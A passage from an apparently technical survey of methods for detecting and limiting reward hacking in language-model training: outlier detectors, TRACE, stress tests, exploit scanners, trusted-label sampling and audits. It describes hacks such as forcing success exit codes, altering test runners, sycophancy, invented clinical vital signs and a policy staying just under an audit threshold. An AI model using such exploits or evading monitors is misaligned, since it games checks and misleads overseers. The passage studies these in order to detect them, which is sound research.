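2. Compress each new answer into a vector s, and calculate its squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ). This gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference answers vary little.
3. Calculate the probability that a reference answer would be at least this far from the mean. If the compressed reference answers follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution.
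4. Flag the answer if this probability is below 0.01.

With 128 numbers, the average d² of reference answers is 128, and the detector flags answers above about 168. The share of flagged answers, which Miao and colleagues call MOP, should be about 1 percent for the reference policy. This is the false alarm rate for unusual answers, but the rate for harmful ones depends on how often an unusual answer is actually worse.

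The researchers tested the detector with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. In place of true labels, they used GPT-4's judgments of whether each answer was repetitive, overly cautious or off the question. Answers GPT-4 marked as hacked were consistently far from the reference answers, while the others stayed close. MOP was low early in training, then rose sharply. GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers with the reference policy's, and the win rate of models trained with an ordinary reward model fell late in training.

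Using MOP to decide when to stop training gave a higher win rate than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty. The appendix on early stopping doesn't give the MOP value at which training stopped. The main text shows the match between outliers and hacks in plots but doesn't give false alarm or miss rates.

Whether outliers matched hacked answers depended on where and how the researchers measured distance. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even in InfoRM, the simpler Euclidean and cosine distances failed to separate hacked answers from normal ones. The researchers needed GPT-4's labels to find this out, so the evidence that the alarm signals hacking comes from labelled cases, even though the alarm itself runs without labels.

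Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for penalizing distant answers. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the compressed features and that preference data limit the weights to a region. The lowest true reward consistent with the data is then the predicted reward minus a penalty that grows with the answer's distance from the reference answers. The true reward of a distant answer is uncertain, so the answer may be good or bad. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models also signals uncertainty. Such signals can help choose a cautious stopping point, but they don't show where the true reward peaks.

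This argument also covers only flaws that the compressed features represent. If human raters overlooked a flaw, InfoRM's training does little to preserve information about it, and answers with that flaw may look like ordinary reference answers.

The researchers also used the distance as a penalty during training, which kept MOP low. But a low MOP is weaker evidence of good answers once training reduces the distance directly. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the models' answers. On prompts about harmful requests, a Llama 2 model trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 39.2 percent of comparisons against one trained with InfoRM alone and lost 16.3 percent.

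In the tests, the detector worked on policies trained against ordinary reward models as well as InfoRM, its own proxy. However, GPT-4 checked for the same three kinds of hacking each time, so the tests provide little evidence of how MOP would respond to a different kind.

### Hidden-state similarity

R2M uses the policy's hidden states, the intermediate values the policy computes while processing an answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues compared these hidden states for pairs of answers that people had labeled as preferred or rejected. Two answers with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Answers with similar hidden states also tended to have similar reward scores.

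These findings don't show which answers are better. If we swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, pairs with matching labels would still match, and their similarities would be the same. Hidden-state similarity could therefore help a developer separate answers into two groups, but the developer would need some true labels to know which group to avoid.

R2M, the method from Huang, Xia and colleagues, feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model. It doesn't use similarity as an alarm, so there is no threshold or detection rate to assess. At each training step, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This needs no new human labels, but it assumes that the higher-scoring answer is better. If that answer is a hack, the update strengthens the reward model's preference for it.

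In the reported tests with the Llama policy, training with R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the policy's win rate from 38.2 to 26.4 percent, so the hidden states contained useful information. However, the accuracy test used answers from a public dataset rather than the unusual answers that optimization finds.

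### How early the reward arrives

Wang and colleagues developed TRACE to catch hacks that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. It cuts off the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average proxy reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A model scores about 0.9 if it can earn full reward after the first 10 percent of its reasoning, and about 0.1 if it needs the first 90 percent.

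The alarm threshold is the average TRACE score of the model before training. During training, a higher score counts as hacking. The method assumes that a hack takes less reasoning than an honest solution and that the original model wasn't already hacking.

The researchers built the loopholes themselves, so they could check whether the model had used one. For loopholes in the prompt, they gave the model a wrong hint and checked whether it now failed. For loopholes in the scoring program, they scored the same answer with a corrected program.

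F1 scores combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hacks detected). On mathematics problems with answers hidden in the prompts, TRACE scored nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor that read the reasoning. On programming problems with solutions in the prompts, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. An F1 of 0.6 means that at least 40 percent of the alarms were false or at least 40 percent of the hacks went undetected.

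TRACE also worked when only some of the training problems had a loophole. Its F1 rose above 0.8 when a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a hidden answer, and when half of them had a faulty scoring program. It caught the minus-sign hack because, even when the researchers cut the model's reasoning short, the model gave negative answers, which earned full reward.

A model that gets better at a task may be able to give the answer earlier in its reasoning. If it still writes long explanations, its TRACE score rises even though it isn't hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions without loopholes and adjusting the threshold accordingly. If the original model already hacks, the threshold will be too high and TRACE may miss later hacks. TRACE also needs written reasoning that it can cut short, so the researchers couldn't use it in one experiment where a small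 model learned to exploit the loophole without writing any.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find a loophole without telling the detector what it was. They divided answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to describe how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the source of the answers. This suggests that TRACE can help find unfamiliar hacks, although the researchers had inserted this loophole themselves and expect real ones to be subtler.

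Like the onset of hacking that Deng and colleagues predicted, an alarm from even a perfect hack detector wouldn't mark the turning point.

### Stress tests

A stress test changes an answer in a way that should not affect its quality and checks whether the proxy score changes. Suppose a developer removes the bullet points from an answer x but keeps its content, producing x′. If the true reward stays the same, then

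U(x′) − U(x) = X(x′) − X(x),

where U is the proxy score and X is its error. The developer can therefore measure a change in the error without a true label, provided the edit really leaves the true reward unchanged.

Repeating the test at different strengths of optimization could even show that the true reward is falling. Suppose that between n = 10 and n = 100, the winners' average proxy score rises by 0.5, while the part of the score due to formatting rises by 0.6. If formatting has no real value and the proxy's other errors don't change on average, the true reward has fallen by 0.1. But if a third of the credit for formatting is deserved, the same proxy scores mean that the true reward has risen by 0.1.

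*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes tests of this kind. They compare scores for short and long versions of the same content, for cautious and confident wording, and for plain and formatted text. The library's documentation recommends at least 30 pairs for each test, with confidence intervals. A developer can run the tests before training to learn what the proxy is likely to overrate, but can't learn from them when a policy will begin to exploit it.

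In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) apply controlled changes to language models and simulated environments to try to separate real improvements from gains made by exploiting formatting or bugs in a physics simulator.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, covered only reinforcement learning, in games, simulated robots and similar environments. It combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, of which 21.3 percent involved hacking. The combined system had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent, so it missed about 18 percent of the hacks and raised false alarms on about 6 percent of the other episodes.

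Two of the six detectors use the true reward, so these results don't show what a detector can do without the true objective. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its normal value, and the other checks for a drop in the correlation between them. Removing either one lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.76, and the paper doesn't report a result with both removed.

For comparison, the researchers tested Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers. Its precision was 70.1 percent and its recall was 64.5 percent, which implies it missed about 36 percent of the hacks and raised false alarms on about 7 percent of the other episodes. The tests held out whole combinations of environment and learning algorithm, so they provide some evidence about performance on new cases. But the researchers used expert labels to tune the settings.

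A 7 percent false alarm rate is a serious problem when hacks are rare. If only 1 percent of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, about 92 percent of alarms would be false. The detector's alarms would therefore be least reliable when hacking starts, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The detection rates in this section do not show which method is best, because each study used different data and a different definition of hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) addresses this by building one benchmark from parts of eleven public datasets that had used different labels and evaluation procedures.

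### Looking for known exploits

When a developer knows how a proxy can fail, looking for that failure may work better than looking for anything unusual. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a detector for three tricks that make faulty programs pass their tests: forcing the exit code that signals success, creating objects that count as equal to everything, and changing how the testing software runs.

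Finding one of these tricks doesn't prove that the program is wrong, because the suspicious code might never run, or the program might have passed without it. The study therefore confirms a hack only if the detector finds a trick and the program passes the ordinary tests but fails under a stricter evaluator. The stricter evaluator provides evidence about whether the program is correct, which the code search does not.

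Developers also use such checks during training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model examined each program that passed its tests, and any program it judged to be a hack received no reward. The developers also looked for identical or very similar programs that had received different grades. When the programs are identical, at least one of the grades must be wrong, so this check can reveal an error in the proxy without a true label.

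A signal that worked on past hacks is most useful when new ones resemble them. Testing it on a proxy or exploit that played no part in its design can strengthen the case for using it, but such a test needs true labels. The signal can also become weaker if developers add it to the reward. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach models to hack in ways that keep the score low. Rewarding models for passing a language model's check for hacks could have the same effect, because training would favor the hacks that the checker misses.

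## Buying a small number of trusted labels

Most of the earlier methods need true labels to set a bound, check that errors are independent or test an alarm. A developer can also buy a few *trusted labels*, which measure the true reward of single outputs and are correct on average, and use them to look for the peak directly. The choice of which outputs to label then matters as much as the number of labels.

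### Where to take the labels

In the almost-perfect-proxy example with q = 1/1,000, it takes about 3,000 labelled reference outputs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one bugged output, because the chance with N labels is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. Best-of-1,000 selects a bugged output 63 percent of the time, so labelling three of its winners gives the same 95 percent chance.

| Outputs the developer labels | Share that are bugged | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing one |
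|---|---|---|
| Reference outputs | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Best-of-10 winners | 1.0% | 300 |
| Best-of-31 winners | 3.1% | 97 |
| Best-of-100 winners | 9.5% | 30 |
| Best-of-1,000 winners | 63% | 3 |

Labelling only the winners reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of samples. Three winners at n = 1,000 still take 3,000 draws from the reference policy, the same number as before. Fewer labels are needed because the proxy ranks the bugged outputs at the top of each batch, which takes almost no compute.

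A bugged winner at n = 1,000 shows that the proxy can fail there, but it doesn't show where the harm began. To estimate the peak, the developer must assume something about m(u), the average true reward at each proxy quantile. One such assumption is that the top fraction q of outputs by proxy score is worthless and that the proxy is accurate for the rest. If 63 of 100 labelled winners at n = 1,000 are bugged, then (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37, which makes q about 1/1,000 and puts the peak near n = 31. The 95 percent interval for the peak runs from about 28 to 37.

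If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far off. Almost no winners at n = 1,000 come from below the top 1 percent of reference outputs. If the proxy also overrated a large group of outputs lower down, the true reward might peak at n = 5, and these labels would contain no evidence of that peak.

Spreading the labels over the proxy quantiles avoids this problem. The developer could score 100,000 reference outputs with the proxy and label 25 from each of four bands: the bottom 90 percent, the next 9 percent, the next 0.9 percent and the top 0.1 percent. A best-of-n winner falls between quantiles a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so the developer can estimate the true reward at each n by weighting the band averages by these probabilities. In the example, all 25 labels from the top band would be 0 and the others would match the proxy, so the estimate would peak near n = 31. A random sample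 of 100 reference outputs would probably miss the bugged ones.

This plan still can't find an error confined to the top millionth of outputs, because 100,000 draws would probably include none of them.

### Calculating the peak from paired scores

HedgeTune, the algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best n from outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. For best-of-n it works as follows:

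1. Collect outputs from the reference policy, with both scores for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u among the collected outputs.
3. For a trial value of n, multiply each true score by (1 + n log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ and add up the results.
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, then round it to a whole number.

The sum approximates the left-hand side of the condition

∫₀¹ m(u)·(1 + n log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

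which sets the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero. At the root, what the developer gains from the highest quantiles, which become more likely to win as n grows, exactly offsets what they lose from the rest. In the almost-perfect-proxy example, the condition simplifies to 1/(n(n + 1)) = −log(1 − q). With q = 1/1,000 the solution is n = 31.1, which rounds to the correct peak.

A root can also be a local minimum of the true reward, because the single-peak theorem behind HedgeTune doesn't hold for every true reward. The developer can avoid these minima by using the same paired scores to estimate the true reward at every n and choosing the n with the highest estimate. This requires no additional labels.

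Khalaf and colleagues also apply the method to *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one at random instead of always taking the top one. The probability of picking an output is proportional to e^(λu), where u is its proxy quantile. At the best λ, u and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs, so raising λ further no longer helps. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of outputs, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

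They describe the need for true scores as a main limitation and suggest a "one-time calibration" with a stronger judge. They did not try to use few labels in their own tests. The gold reward model scored 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total.

With far fewer labels, paired scores from reference outputs give little information about large n. Suppose a developer has M labelled reference outputs. To estimate the true reward at n, the developer weights each output by n·uⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, the few outputs with the highest u get nearly all the weight. The estimate is about as precise as a plain average of M(2n − 1)/n² labels, or roughly 2M/n for large n.

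As n grows, the winner also becomes more likely to score higher than every output the developer has labelled. Each of the n new draws and M labelled outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so this chance is n/(n + M). The table uses M = 1,000.

| n | Equivalent number of labels | Chance that the winner outranks every labelled output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 9% |
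| 1,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 91% |

At n = 10,000 the developer is extrapolating, whatever formula they use. Even at moderate n, the result depends on how many bugged outputs the sample happens to include. In the almost-perfect-proxy example, 1,000 reference labels contain no bugged output 37 percent of the time. The estimated curve then has no peak, and a developer who followed it would keep optimizing until nearly every output was worthless. With one bugged output in the sample, the estimated peak is near n = 32, with two it is near 22, and with three it is near 18. These differences matter little, since stopping at 18 loses less than 0.01 of true reward.

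### Repairing the proxy

Labels can also correct the proxy before the developer optimizes it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a protocol in which the developer labels a small sample of outputs, uses the labels to correct the proxy, and then optimizes the corrected proxy at a strength chosen in advance. The paper examines which distribution the sample should come from.

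They prove that the regret of the final policy, compared with optimizing the true reward directly at the same strength λ, is at most

(λ/2) × C × (variance of the corrected proxy's error on the labelling distribution).

Here regret includes the KL penalty. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a policy the developer might end up with to its probability of being chosen for labelling. C is huge if such a policy could often produce an output that is almost never chosen for labelling.

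*Envelope sampling* keeps C as small as possible. For each output, it takes the highest probability assigned by any policy optimized for a reward function the developer considers possible. It then rescales these values to sum to 1. In practice, the developer optimizes the original proxy, draws outputs from the resulting policy and rejects some, keeping a larger share of those the policy rarely produces.

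The set of possible reward functions has to be limited, or every output would qualify equally. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie near the original proxy. Each one's difference from the original proxy must have a variance below one limit and a range below another, under the policy optimized against that proxy. They acknowledge that a developer typically cannot verify this assumption. It is similar to the earlier bounds on mean-square error, but applies to the optimized policy's outputs instead of the reference policy's.

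#### How many labels the repair takes

Their main example has one good output and K bad ones, which the proxy wrongly prefers. The reference policy produces a bad output with total probability ε, split equally among the K. A label corrects the proxy's score for that one output and no other. If optimization is strong enough to expose the errors, then:

- With labels from the reference policy, K/(2ε) × log(K/(8 log(1/δ))) labels or fewer leave at least 4 log(1/δ) bad outputs uncorrected, with probability at least 1 − δ.
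- With envelope labels, 2(K + 1) × log(K/δ) labels are enough to correct every bad output, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For K = 100, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives about 71,400 labels and the second about 1,540. With 71,000 reference labels, there is at least a 95 percent chance that 12 or more bad outputs remain uncorrected. In that case, the optimized policy produces a bad output at least 11 percent of the time. The theorem also shows that no way of choosing outputs works reliably with 71 labels, because each bad output needs its own label.

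The method that needs 71,000 labels needs so many because the developer must find nearly all of the bad outputs. Finding the first one takes only about 3,000. Both methods would need far fewer labels if each label could correct a whole class of similar mistakes, as a person editing a grading rubric hopes to do.

The envelope figure is favourable for a different reason. The example has only one good output, whereas a language model has countless rare, harmless outputs that envelope sampling can't distinguish from harmful ones until someone labels them. In simulations with four bad outputs, overrated to different degrees, envelope sampling removed over 90 percent of the regret with 16 labels when there were 5 outputs in total, but needed 32 labels when there were 9 and 64 when there were 17.

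#### Tests on language models

In a test of sycophancy, a model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate rose from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent after optimization against a 27-billion-parameter judge. The rate was still 33.5 percent with 256 labels from the original model, but 2.1 percent with 256 envelope labels. With a 9-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 37.0 and 2.3 percent.

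These counts include repeats. The test had 58 questions with two possible answers each, so many of the 256 draws were answers the developer had already labelled and wouldn't pay for again. With 58 distinct labels and the larger judge, the error was 36.9 percent with labels from the original model and 19.4 percent with envelope labels. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 33.5 and 2.1 percent.

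Most of the benefit came from labelling the outputs of an optimized policy. When the researchers skipped the rejection step, 256 labels on the policy's outputs reduced the error to 4.8 percent. The rejection step mattered more in the simulations with four bad outputs, because the optimized policy concentrated on the most overrated one and rarely produced the other three.

A second test was closer to practical use. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs. The judge therefore overrated notes with invented blood pressures and heart rates, which the original model rarely wrote. Another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's rubric. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, rated the results from 0 to 1.

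| Training updates | Quality, labels from the original model | Quality, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

After 128 updates, 19.8 percent of notes in the first group contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0 percent in the second. Labelling unfiltered notes from the optimized model worked at least as well as envelope sampling in this test and gave a quality of 0.680 after 64 updates.

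The repair did not locate a turning point. Each corrected judge rated its own trained model above the untrained one, even the judge whose model had become worse. Only the ratings from GPT-5.6 Terra show the decline after 32 updates. A developer with the better-corrected judge would still have needed such ratings to know that 128 updates were safe, and would need more to know whether 1,000 would be.

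#### A repaired proxy can have a peak too

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, choose what to label in a similar way, using the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators from Pan and colleagues. They collect preferences between the behavior of a policy trained on the proxy and that of a reference policy, then train a neural network on those preferences to correct the proxy. The training discourages changes where the proxy already ranks the two behaviors correctly. Where it doesn't, the training favors lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising the score of the better one.

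The researchers used the true reward to simulate the human answers. Their method matched or outperformed the alternatives, usually with fewer comparisons. The repaired proxies for traffic and epidemic policy held up under longer training than the repair process had used. But in the glucose task, longer training eventually made the true result worse, so the repair had not removed the turning point there.

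Developers can repeat the repair by collecting new labels on the latest policy and retraining the reward model. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank with each round but did not disappear, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### The cost of measuring the curve

A developer can avoid assumptions about the proxy by measuring the true reward at several strengths of optimization and comparing the averages. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 1 at each strength, and that the developer buys N independent labels at each of two strengths. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of √(2/N). For a difference of 0.1 to equal the 95 percent margin of error,

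1.96 × √(2/N) = 0.1, so N = 2 × (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 770.

With 770 labels at each strength, the developer would still miss a real difference of 0.1 about half the time. The developer needs about 1,570 at each strength for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Near a smooth peak, the loss of true reward is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the peak. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of that loss, and therefore roughly to the fourth power of the distance. Halving the distance multiplies it by about 16.

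In the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 put the peak at n = 147, where the true reward is 1 standard deviation above its starting level. The table lists the range of n over which the true reward stays within a given amount of its peak, and the number of labels needed to distinguish either end of that range from the peak.

| Loss of true reward, in standard deviations | Range of n | Labels at each strength |
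|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 to 2,800 | 770 |
| 0.025 | 45 to 580 | 12,300 |
| 0.00625 | 80 to 285 | 197,000 |

A developer can therefore get within 0.1 of the best true reward with few trusted labels, but finding the exact peak would take more labels than the gain could justify. Any n from 17 to 2,800 achieves the first goal, so measuring at n = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would include two suitable values, 100 and 1,000. This approach requires the curve to be smooth between the measured optimization strengths, which is not guaranteed for a training run.

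Reusing draws reduces the number of labels the comparison needs. For each question, the developer can draw 2n outputs and find the winner among the first n and the winner among all 2n. Half the time these are the same output, so the difference is zero and no label is needed. If scores are otherwise independent, about 380 questions give a margin of error of 0.1, and only 190 of them need two labels each, for a total of about 380 labels instead of 1,540.

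Picking the optimization strength with the highest noisy average reintroduces selection bias, so the true reward measured at that strength is too high on average. A fresh set of labels at the same strength gives an unbiased estimate.

### Checking during a training run

In reinforcement learning, a developer can't try every optimization strength at once, so the labels have to be collected during the run. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) presented an early method for systems that combine several reward models. The method looks for each reward model's *proxy point*, the score beyond which further increases go with worse true performance. These points depended on the correlation between the reward models, so measuring each model on its own could give the wrong limits.

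The training method then treats the proxy points as constraints. It adjusts the weight on each reward model during the run to keep that model's score within the useful range. Finding the points required true evaluations. One version of the method makes these evaluations periodically during a single run and uses a gradient-free search to choose the next candidate points.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used this approach as a baseline with a single reward model. It found the proxy point by training without a KL penalty and plotting the proxy scores against the gold model's scores. A limit on the proxy score can enforce a stopping point that is already known, but finding that point requires true scores.

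#### Stopping after a decline

A simpler rule is to evaluate the model at intervals and stop when it gets worse. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) stop a run after two declines in a row and keep the best saved copy. They report that 98.3 percent of the runs they stopped were over-optimizing and that they wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs.

The experiment was a simulation with no language models. The researchers generated the curves from formulas. Of the reinforcement learning runs, 60 percent peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through training, and the rest improved to the end. The results show how well the rule recognizes a clear peak, but not how often real curves have one.

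The simulation is still useful for judging how many labels each evaluation needs. Zhang and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise in the evaluation scores. If each score is the share of outputs that pass a check, and about half pass, each standard deviation corresponds to a number of labels.

| Noise | Labels per evaluation | Stopped runs that were over-optimizing | Over-optimizing runs that the rule stopped |
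|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81% | 70% |

A hundred labels per evaluation may be enough when the decline is between 0.10 and 0.30, as it was in these curves. A plateau is harder to interpret because, with six evaluations of a completely flat curve, noise alone produces two declines in a row about half the time. Stopping on a plateau loses little true reward if the curve would have stayed flat, but more if it would have risen again.

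#### Random audits

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) use trusted labels during training. They treat the policy as a firm that earns undeserved rewards from its regulator, the proxy. They audit each output with probability p. An *audit* replaces the output's proxy reward with its gold reward and, if the proxy had overrated the output by more than a set tolerance, subtracts a fine of F times the excess.

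They held the audit rate times the fine (p × F) at 1, so fines were heavier when audits were rarer. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters. Separate language model judges compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's, because the gold reward had been used in training and was no longer a neutral measure.

| Audit probability | Fine multiplier F | Win rate against the starting policy |
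|---|---|---|
| none | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Across all runs with fines on randomly chosen outputs, each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of this to rare, very large fines making training unstable. Frequent audits also put more gold reward into the training signal, but using the gold reward on 5 percent of outputs, without any fines, raised the win rate only to 68.0 percent.

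The audits required many labels because each run produced 307,200 outputs. Auditing 2 percent of them took about 6,100 gold scores, and auditing 20 percent took about 61,000. The researchers also tried auditing outputs on which two proxies disagreed strongly. This method reached the highest win rate of the partial audits, 73.1 percent, but was no more efficient per audit than random selection. Weak evidence suggested that the policy learned to keep the disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit.

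Audits change what the policy learns, so they may move or remove the peak, but they don't locate it. The peak's exact location can also matter little. In one unaudited run, the gold reward was highest at step 370 of 600 and then stayed roughly flat, with no significant drop, while the proxy reward kept rising. Stopping at step 370 would have saved computing time but gained almost no true reward. Wang, Du and colleagues think the KL penalty kept the policy from moving far enough to do much harm.

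### When the trusted judge is itself a proxy

Most of these experiments used a stronger model as the source of truth, and a developer with a limited budget may do the same. Whether this moves the measured peak depends on how the stronger model's errors change as optimization proceeds.

As with a held-out proxy, the peak stays in place if the judge's average error is the same at every strength. Errors that only make the judge less precise don't move the peak either, but locating it then takes more labels. If a judge marks both right and wrong answers correctly 85 percent of the time, a difference of 0.10 in the share of right answers changes its approval rate by only 0.07, so the developer needs about twice as many labels.

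The measured peak moves if optimization also finds outputs that fool the judge. In the earlier example with the peak at n = 147, suppose the judge overrates the winners by 0.2d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The measured curve is then d(1.2 − 0.25d), which peaks at n = 860. The true reward there is 0.96, compared with 1.00 at the true peak. The loss is small because the peak is broad, but it would be larger if the judge shared more of the proxy's errors. A judge that shared all of them would never show a decline.

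A developer can limit this risk by having people check the judge on winners from the strengths being compared. If the judge scores many winners at each strength and people label a few of them, subtracting the judge's average error on the labeled winners from its average score on all the winners gives an unbiased estimate of the average human score. The human labels are then needed only to estimate the disagreement between people and the judge. If that disagreement has half the standard deviation of the human scores, about 190 human labels at each strength give the same precision as 770 without the judge, as long as judge scores are plentiful.

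Agreement between two strong models is a poor substitute for this check. Wang, Du and colleagues used two gold reward models from the same series, which agreed on 91.4 percent of answer pairs. Three judges from other model families agreed with the combined gold reward on only 85 to 87 percent. The two gold models may therefore share some preferences that other judges lack, and a peak measured with them may partly reflect those preferences.

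Human labels can be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that their measured curves leave out a second source of over-optimization, the gap between the labels and what people intend. A rater may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, such as a confident explanation with a mistake they didn't notice. If such answers become more common with optimization, the ratings may keep rising after the true reward has peaked. With more ratings of the same kind, the developer would only estimate the wrong peak more precisely. Finding the right one would require better ratings, for example from raters who have more time and a way to check the facts.
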